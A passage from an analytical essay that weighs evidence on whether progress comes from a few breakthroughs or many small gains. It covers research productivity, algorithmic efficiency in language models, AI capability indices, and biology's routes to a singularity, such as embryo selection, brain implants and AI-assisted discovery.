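Average disruptiveness scores fell sharply between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 for papers in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average for computer and communications patents fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed about the same. The averages fell because there were far more of the less disruptive ones, so even if the study's measurements are right, they don't show that breakthroughs had stopped.

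Critics then found that many older papers have no recorded references because the database is incomplete. A paper with no recorded references can't share any sources with later papers, so it gets the highest possible score of 1 if anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the falling share of such papers explains most of the decline. They also found that a fault in the plotting software had left these papers out of the original graphs.

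Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2024), in *Is there a secular decline in disruptive patents?*, found a similar problem with patents. The original data left out citations to patents from before 1976, which made early patents look more disruptive than they were. Correcting this made the decline much smaller. Park and colleagues have replied that a decline remains after they remove the works without references. The size of the decline is too uncertain to be strong evidence for either account.

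*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the most useful numbers for the growth models. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. If a technology grows by 10% a year with 100 researchers and later needs 200 to grow just as fast, its research productivity has halved.

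"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity has fallen in almost every area it covers. Keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s without raising the growth rate, and research productivity has halved about every 13 years. It has fallen similarly in research on crop yields and medicine. Moore's law held steady because research effort grew rapidly, and progress would have slowed if companies had kept their research teams at their 1971 size.

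The result depends somewhat on measuring progress in percentages. An increase from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as one from a billion to two billion, although the second adds a million times as many. But percentages are the right unit for asking whether exponential growth can continue.

### What changes when machines do the research

Humans did all the research behind these records, so the records are a better measure of the drag on progress than of the feedback that machine researchers would add. In the growth models, a technology that does all its own research can run away even as research productivity falls, if the drag is below 1 and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research.

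Bloom and colleagues estimate a drag of only about 0.2 for Moore's law, because chips improved by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. Their estimate for the whole economy is about 3.1. The estimate for chips is well inside the range where a runaway is possible, and the one for the economy is well outside it. Neither estimate settles whether a runaway would happen, since doubling the number of transistors doesn't double the number of chip researchers, and people still have to build the factories. But the slowdown that people cite most often against a singularity is in chips, where the drag is unusually weak.

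Grace and her colleagues found large, robust jumps in 32% of the 38 AI Impacts trends, but these trends have a similar gap, since none measured a technology that could take over the work of improving itself. The percentage is a reasonable starting point if AI develops like other human inventions, but a poor one if AI does its own research. The individual cases are more useful for ruling out general claims. The telegraph shows that technology sometimes jumps, and penicillin shows that even a great invention may not show up as a jump.

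Faster thinking could also have removed some of the Manhattan Project's delays, but not all of them. Machine researchers might have chosen uranium in an afternoon and avoided years of mistaken ideas about beryllium. They would still have had to wait for workers to build the enrichment plants and reactors, and for those to produce enough material for a bomb. An advance that needs only new software would not involve this wait.

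Printing is probably the closest thing to a precedent, because it made research itself easier by spreading ideas more cheaply. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the number of books in Western Europe when the press arrived, but its data has only one point every 50 or 100 years, so a sudden rise would be hard to see. Growth did speed up, with the number of books doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. But a printer could copy only what people had written down, and each new researcher still took about twenty years to grow up and learn to use it. A company could copy a machine researcher as easily as a printer copies a book, and we can't learn from earlier inventions how much faster research would go without that wait.

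## What has driven progress in AI so far

AI has a much shorter record than ships or explosives, but most accounts of a singularity depend on AI. Since about 2012, researchers have published thousands of changes to the way programs learn, and companies have bought far more computing power to train them. A handful of those changes seem to account for most of the measured gains in efficiency. But the biggest of them would have helped much less without the extra chips, and the chips got better through many small improvements.

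### Two ways to find out what mattered

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress, the saving in computation that comes from better methods, by fitting a trend to data on many published models. They note when each model appeared, how well it performs and how much computation its training used, then credit better methods with any improvement that extra computation doesn't explain.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's 2013 conclusion that gains in several areas of computing tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

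A fitted trend doesn't show what caused the gain. Efficiency would rise by a factor close to 22,000 after about fourteen changes that each doubled it, or after two that each multiplied it by 150. The rate of improvement is also very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from the research group Epoch AI, collects estimates whose error bars run from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold gain per year. Companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and some of the estimates assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The post's author made that assumption in one of his own papers, and concedes that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of what he found.

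Researchers can also test which changes mattered by experiment. In an ablation, they take a modern model, put back the older version of one component, retrain it, and measure how much more computation it needs to match its original performance. Each result requires training a new model, so the models are usually small.

### One large change and many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing factor of 22,000 using ablations, which test a model with individual components removed or replaced. They started from a tiny language model with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers a model learns. The two largest gains, of 87% each, came from a better rule for adjusting the parameters and a change in how the model keeps its internal signals in a manageable range. A newer way of representing word order gave a 44% gain,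 and a newer version of the function inside each artificial neuron gave 17%. Changing how the speed of learning varies during training made less than 5% difference.

The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains implied. The researchers built a "retro" model with four of the old components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one part at a time therefore tends to exaggerate each part's contribution.

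Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total at this scale was about 76, which is nearly 300 times too small.

They found much of the rest by comparing two designs at different scales. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The most common kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The transformer, which replaced it, processes all the words in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next word. No model can get the loss to zero because language is partly unpredictable, and they put this floor at 1.9. Above the floor, both designs followed a power law, where *C* is the computation used in training:

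loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. With ten times as much computation, the avoidable part of the loss falls by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. This sounds like a small difference, but it compounds with every further factor of ten. The figures below follow from the fitted curves:

| Operations used to train the transformer | Computation an LSTM needs to match it |
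|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 times as much |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 37 times as much |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 220 times as much |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,300 times as much |

So the size of the transformer's advantage varies. In the first row, the whole advantage is smaller than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law gives in ten years. At the scale of the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text for 3.7, and all other changes together for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72%, and the transformer and the better balance together 88%.

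The total depends heavily on extrapolation, since the largest experiments used less than 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the 2023 models used over ten thousand times as many. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% wider or narrower, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also warn that few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Earlier evidence on the exponents is mixed. One study they cite found that transformers also improved faster with scale in speech models, but another found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids in translation. The share due to a few large changes is probably more reliable than the total, because it stayed above half in all of their checks.

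### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year and changes nothing else about its methods. Each new model uses computation more efficiently than an LSTM, by a wider margin than the last. A trend fitted to these models would show smooth exponential progress in algorithms, even though nobody has invented anything since the first one. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

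A single invention from 2017, combined with a growing supply of chips, could produce much the same smooth curve of algorithmic progress as many small inventions adding up. This weakens a common argument for the accumulation account, which treats the smooth curve as evidence of many small inventions.

Whether better algorithms need more computation to be useful also affects whether better software could cause a runaway without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only as far as there is enough computation to use it. Machine researchers could then invent far better algorithms and gain almost nothing until someone built more data centers. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more computation every year. With a fixed number of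 chips, they might have looked for different methods.

Better training data is the main rival explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different pairings of recipe and text. At the largest scale they tested, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The best collections came from larger scrapes of the web and better filters, including programs that predict which pages will help a model learn. These changes are closer to many modest improvements than to one discovery.

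The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, from 2019, was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also used small models, which probably benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless material. They think the main contribution of newer recipes was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

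### Many benchmarks on one scale

Both studies measured efficiency. To measure what AI can do, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a benchmark is useful only for a few years at most. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and in neither case can anyone see which model is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one long scale. They gave each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, and assumed that

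score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability (*C*) equals a benchmark's difficulty (*D*) scores 50%. The slope (*s*) is high if the benchmark's questions are similarly hard, and low if they range from easy to very hard. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that fit them best. Two models can be compared this way even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

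The calculation does not use dates, but the capability of the best models rose fairly steadily over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate algorithmic progress. To measure how much extra computation improves capability when the methods stay the same, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained at several sizes in the same way. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six a year, with a plausible range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between the families, since two imply a factor of four or five a year and the third implies 20. Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods help equally at every level of computation, which Gundlach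 and colleagues' experiments contradict. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but didn't have enough data to test it.

They then looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. On its own, this is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the increase fell just short of the threshold of 2 they had set, and the same test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration.

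Later data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's updated version of the scale in different units, makes this more convincing. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the best score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and 12.5 points in the ten months after, or about 15 points a year in both periods. So the index shows that progress sped up once and has since continued at a roughly steady rate.

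Progress at one company, Anthropic, may have about doubled more recently. The website Globaia reports that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, made this estimate in November 2026 using Anthropic's own version of the index. METR said the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

A straight line on the index doesn't prove that ability grows steadily, because the size of a point depends on the index's formula. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

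### Three candidates for a breakthrough

The transformer is arguably the largest single advance. A team mostly from Google introduced it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Its main component, attention, lets a model draw directly on the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one. Translation researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014. The 2017 team removed the recurrent part and combined attention with recent methods for training networks with many layers. Removing recurrence let chips process all the words of a passage at the same time.

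No trend jumped when the transformer was introduced in 2017. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it scored about two points higher than the previous best system, which had scored about 26. That was a good result, but nobody could have predicted the next decade of progress from it. Gundlach and colleagues' curves suggest that this was because the transformer's advantage was modest at small scales and grew as companies trained larger models. They point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones, in which case researchers could easily discard a method as important as the transformer.

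The second candidate is scaling, the decision to train much larger models on much more data. It combined chips developed for video games, text people had put on the web for other reasons, and a great deal of money. Researchers had shown by 2017 that errors fall predictably as data grows, and OpenAI published similar scaling laws for language models in 2020. Training computation for language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude in a decade, according to earlier work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and the loss kept falling along the same line on a logarithmic graph.

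Part of the gain from scaling came from correcting a mistake about how to scale. According to OpenAI's 2020 formula, a developer with a hundred times as much computation should train a model about 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla to show that text mattered more than this formula implied. Under their own formula, the model should be 8 times as large and trained on 12.5 times as much text. This rebalancing gave the factor of 3.7 above and required no new kind of network.

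According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. On this view, breakthroughs alternate with periods of smaller advances, because researchers spend years building on each big idea.

The third candidate is reinforcement learning for reasoning, the only one of the three that clearly changed a trend. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Reinforcement learning had already produced champion Go programs by 2016, and researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they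 write out the steps. The method also needed language models good enough to get some hard problems right by chance, because otherwise they would have had no successes to learn from.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. Epoch AI also can't separate the effect of the new training used for reasoning models from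 that of the extra computation models began to use for each answer at about the same time.

These results may also explain why Ho and colleagues' change of pace came five months before the first reasoning model. They fitted a trend with a single bend, which can't represent a jump. The reasoning models' line rises 14 points a year and the other models' line rises 6. If you extend the reasoning models' line backward, the two meet in about the spring of 2024.

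By the measure that AI Impacts used for other technologies, the jump was small. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, that would have taken about two years instead of six months, so the jump was worth roughly a year and a half of progress. The lasting change of pace matters more. The advance also didn't depend on one company for long. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that scored higher than o1-preview, though DeepSeek had the large advantage of already knowing that the approach worked.

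### How gradual gains become jumps

Epoch's index rose steadily while scores on single benchmarks jumped, and Ho and colleagues' formula shows how both can happen. If a benchmark has a slope of 8 and models improve by 0.55 units a year, the best scores at six-month intervals would be about 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The models improve by the same amount in each interval, but the score rises from 10% to 90% in the middle year.

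Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an error in any of them ruins it, and engineers keep halving the error rate:

| Chance of an error at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 73% |

The most striking recent leap was in AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, humans can solve all of them. In March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the same conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

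Under the formula, steady progress multiplies the odds, meaning the score divided by its shortfall from 100%, by the same amount each month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's results for July 2026. The odds therefore rose about 86-fold in the four months from late March to July 24, roughly tripling every month. They then nearly quadrupled in the six weeks to September 3, an only slightly slower pace. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they look more like rapid, steady improvement than a single jump. They don't show whether the pace was unusual, because scores would rise just as sharply at an ordinary pace of progress if the test's games were all about equally hard.

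ARC Prize considers Astra a "step-function change" in what AI can do. It also noticed that the best systems may fail to understand a game, but once they understand it, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people. If each game has such a threshold of understanding, a small improvement that takes a model past many of these thresholds at once will raise its score a great deal.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

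| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Both columns use the same model, so the bottleneck in the first was probably its memory between moves. Removing that bottleneck raised the score at high effort by 45 points and cut the cost of the test from about $41,000 to $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score with that same harness, 62.7%.

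A jump that comes from crossing a threshold can still matter. A company can't use a program that finishes a 50-step job one time in 200, but it might well use one that finishes three times out of four. The program would seem to the company's customers to have suddenly started working, even though the engineers had seen its error rate fall steadily for years.

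## What biology has contributed, and whether it feeds back into computing

The recent gains in AI came from chips, data and programming methods, with little visible help from biology. The view that a singularity would come from many small advances gives biology a much larger role. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, the historian Bess (2016) expects genetics, brain implants and AI to transform human life over many decades, "piecemeal, in untidy increments and jumps". Whether such changes could turn into a runaway depends partly on how much biology helps computing, since in the two-field growth model the fields can't start a joint runaway unless each helps the other.

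### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the best-studied version of Vinge's biological route. It has four steps:

1. Researchers compare the DNA of a very large number of people with their test results or years of education. They estimate how much each common genetic variant raises or lowers the result, and the sum of these estimates is a person's genetic score.
2. A couple has in vitro fertilization (IVF), which usually produces several embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA.
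3. Each embryo has a different random half of each parent's genes, so their scores differ as the scores of siblings do.
4. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain over a random embryo depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and genetic scores vary about 0.7 times as much among siblings as among strangers. This gives

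gain = *i* × 10.6 × √*q*

where *q* is the share of the population's IQ differences that the score explains, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best of a group is expected to be above its average. That is about 1.16 for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten.

| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
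| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The last row matches the projection by Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. They assumed, in effect, a genetic score that perfectly captures the additive effects of genes, which nobody has. Karavani and colleagues (2019) used existing scores, which explained about 5% of the differences in intelligence, and expected a gain of about 2.5 points. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that common variants explain at least a third of the differences, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about nine points.

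Karavani and colleagues also tried the method on 28 large families with grown children. They used height, which genetic scores predict much better than they predict intelligence. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

Scores have improved since 2019 because researchers have data on more people. In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began selling embryo reports that include predicted intelligence. Nobody can yet check how the selected children turn out as adults. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, fertility clinics don't offer such screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready. The scores work best for people who resemble those in the original studies, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains,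 and they describe groups much better than individuals.

Even a gain of three points, from an average IQ of 100 to 103, would nearly double the share of people who score above 145, from about 1.3 in a thousand to about 2.6. But IVF accounts for only about one in forty American births, so if every IVF clinic achieved this gain, the number of such people in a generation would rise by about 2%.

Children born from selected embryos would also have to grow up before they could do research. An embryo selected in 2026 might become a researcher in about 2055. If the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling every two years, it will have doubled 14 times by then. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of embryo selection over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

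Eggs and sperm made from stem cells could remove most of this delay. A laboratory could select an embryo, turn its cells into new eggs and sperm, and repeat the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from five rounds at no more than 65 points, still far more than ordinary selection could achieve. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown this way, but not humans. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had the wrong chromosomes. Large gains from embryo selection therefore depend on a breakthrough in reproductive biology that hasn't happened yet.

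### Linking brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces could in principle help people who are already researchers, but for now they are experimental medical devices. A surgeon places electrodes in or on the brain, and a program learns which patterns of activity go with an intended movement, then moves a cursor or produces words. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials.

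The first user of Neuralink's implant, a man with paralysis below the shoulders, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second in 2024, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's engineers using an ordinary mouse. His rate was 240 times the two bits a minute that people could send in 2002, a doubling roughly every 2.8 years. Also in 2024, Card and colleagues reported that a man with motor neuron disease could speak through an implant at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% accuracy. These results are remarkable for people who have lost the ability to move or speak, but a healthy researcher can type faster.

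More electrodes may not let people send information to a computer much faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, estimates that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act at only about 10, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If the limit is in how the brain chooses what to do, a faster connection out of the brain won't raise it. A faster connection into the brain probably wouldn't help much either, because healthy eyes already take in far more than the million bits per second that Vinge imagined for a link to the optic nerve.

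An implant might instead improve what happens inside the brain. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They recorded the activity there when each patient remembered an image correctly, then stimulated the region with similar patterns. Short-term recall improved by about 35%. This is the closest anyone has come to the memory implant in Kurzweil's series of small steps, and it worked even though nobody fully understands how the brain stores memories. But the study was small, and these patients often have memory problems, so the result may not carry over to healthy people.

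A computer could also do some of the thinking and send the results directly to its user's brain. Most of the added ability would then come from AI, which could give the same answers on a screen without surgery.

### Copying a brain

The most radical biological route is brain emulation, running a copy of a particular brain as a computer program. Researchers would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and trace every cell and connection. They would then have to work out how each cell behaves. If this worked, a company could make thousands of copies of a good researcher, so emulation could be biology's largest contribution to computing.

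Brain maps are improving quickly. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A year later, the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse brain with about 500 million connections.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Software did most of the tracing for FlyWire's map of a fly brain, but people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. Better software could reduce this enormously, which would be another case of computing helping biology.

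Simulating a brain also takes more than a wiring map. Forty years after the worm's map appeared, no simulation reproduces all of the worm's behavior, partly because the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals in the body alter it. Shiu and colleagues (2024) got further with the fly. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire, and their model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This was more than many people expected from wiring alone, though a feeding reflex is far simpler than doing research. Tracing and simulating a human brain both depend on better AI and more computing power, so a human emulation seems more likely to follow powerful AI than to cause it.

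### How computing has helped biology

Examples of computing helping biology are much easier to find than examples of the reverse. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. The price fell by a factor of about 180,000, more than a hundred times the factor Moore's law would have predicted.

More than half of the halvings in the price of DNA sequencing came between 2007 and 2011, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. By AI Impacts' measure, this jump equaled about 12 years of progress at the earlier rate. Cheap computing was necessary because a computer has to piece the fragments together, but chemistry and optics contributed at least as much to the new machines. People who attribute the fall in price to computing therefore give computing too much credit.

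The credit is clearer for protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most shapes about as accurately as experiments could. By 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million predictions, while biologists had determined about 190,000 structures in half a century of laboratory work.

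AlphaFold is probably the best example of one advance in computing transforming part of biology, but Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to a narrow, specialized collection of data that scientists had built up over decades. Few other areas of biology have such a collection.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, help in a more ordinary way. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool contrasts them with AlphaFold. He expects agents to take over the slow analysis and coordination that delay discoveries, leaving people to make the discoveries. This fits the accumulation account well, because no single time saving would matter much.

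One example is the design of binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as antibodies do. Designing one usually takes several kinds of expertise and days of running software. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, put the working knowledge for this work into one prompt for Anthropic's model Claude. The prompt didn't specify where on the target the binder should attach or what sequence it should have. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the binders, but the findings are Anthropic's own and have had no outside peer review.

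Anthropic also gave Claude the raw files from a laboratory's chemical analysis. Claude finished one report within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. But The Next Web notes that a chemist needs only about 30 to 60 minutes per sample for this work. Most of the four days presumably went on other things, which faster analysis wouldn't shorten.

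Some laboratories are automating the experiments too. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how an OpenAI model designed experiments for a robot-run laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, then used the results to design more. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes* (2026) describes similar work at the University of Illinois, where researchers reported that in four weeks they made one enzyme about 16 times as active and another about 26 times as active under the desired conditions. Enzymes suit this approach because a robot can make hundreds of versions and measure each one quickly, which nobody can do with treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

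### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) made a more ambitious claim, that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters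 long, beside one of the genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic called the system ART.

Anthropic says this work would take an expert weeks or months. The agents spent a combined 20,000 hours or so on it, or about ten years of full-time work, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from their numbers. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told CNN that AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack because it can quickly follow very many unproductive paths. He thinks it is less good at imaginative breakthroughs.

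Nobody yet knows what ART does. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments. The results suggest that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but they haven't shown that it can edit genes. A group at Stanford has independently described a similar but distinct system.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already made essentially the same finding. The group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of New York Times reporting, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules that go with them more than a year ago. The group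 used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found without help. Mestre had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. His information might have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Finkelstein points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. It isn't clear from the public evidence how much they contributed.

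How much sooner the discovery came because of AI matters more for a singularity than who made it first. If Mestre is right, people had found the enzymes four years earlier, and Claude's search mainly affected when the world heard about them. If Anthropic is right about Claude's independence, a general-purpose model can now do in a day a kind of search that used to take an expert months. That would be valuable, but it would speed up only the first stage of a long process.

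### Waiting for experiments and patients

The history of CRISPR gives an idea of how long the later stages can take:

| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Biologists report strange repeats in the DNA of a bacterium |
| 2007 | An experiment shows that such repeats help bacteria resist viruses |
| 2012 | Researchers turn the system into a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place |
| 2023 | Regulators approve the first medicine based on it |

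AI could probably have shortened the first 20 years a great deal, since for much of that time few people were interested in the repeats. The last 11 would have been harder to shorten, because companies had to develop a treatment, give it to patients and watch them for months or years to see whether they stayed well.

BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, found that new drugs took 10.5 years on average to get from the first human trial to approval, and that drugs entering trials between 2011 and 2020 had only about an 8% chance of approval. AI might raise that chance by choosing better candidates. If the chance doubled, companies would get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials, but each trial would take as long as before.

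Covid vaccines show how fast testing can go in an emergency. Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it eleven months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days. The trials went quickly because governments paid for factories in advance and the virus was so common that infections soon appeared in the unvaccinated group.

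Drug research has also not become cheaper overall, despite better computers. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Computing power per dollar rose more than a millionfold over the same period. The decline might have been worse without computers, but it is hard to argue that faster computing automatically speeds up medicine.

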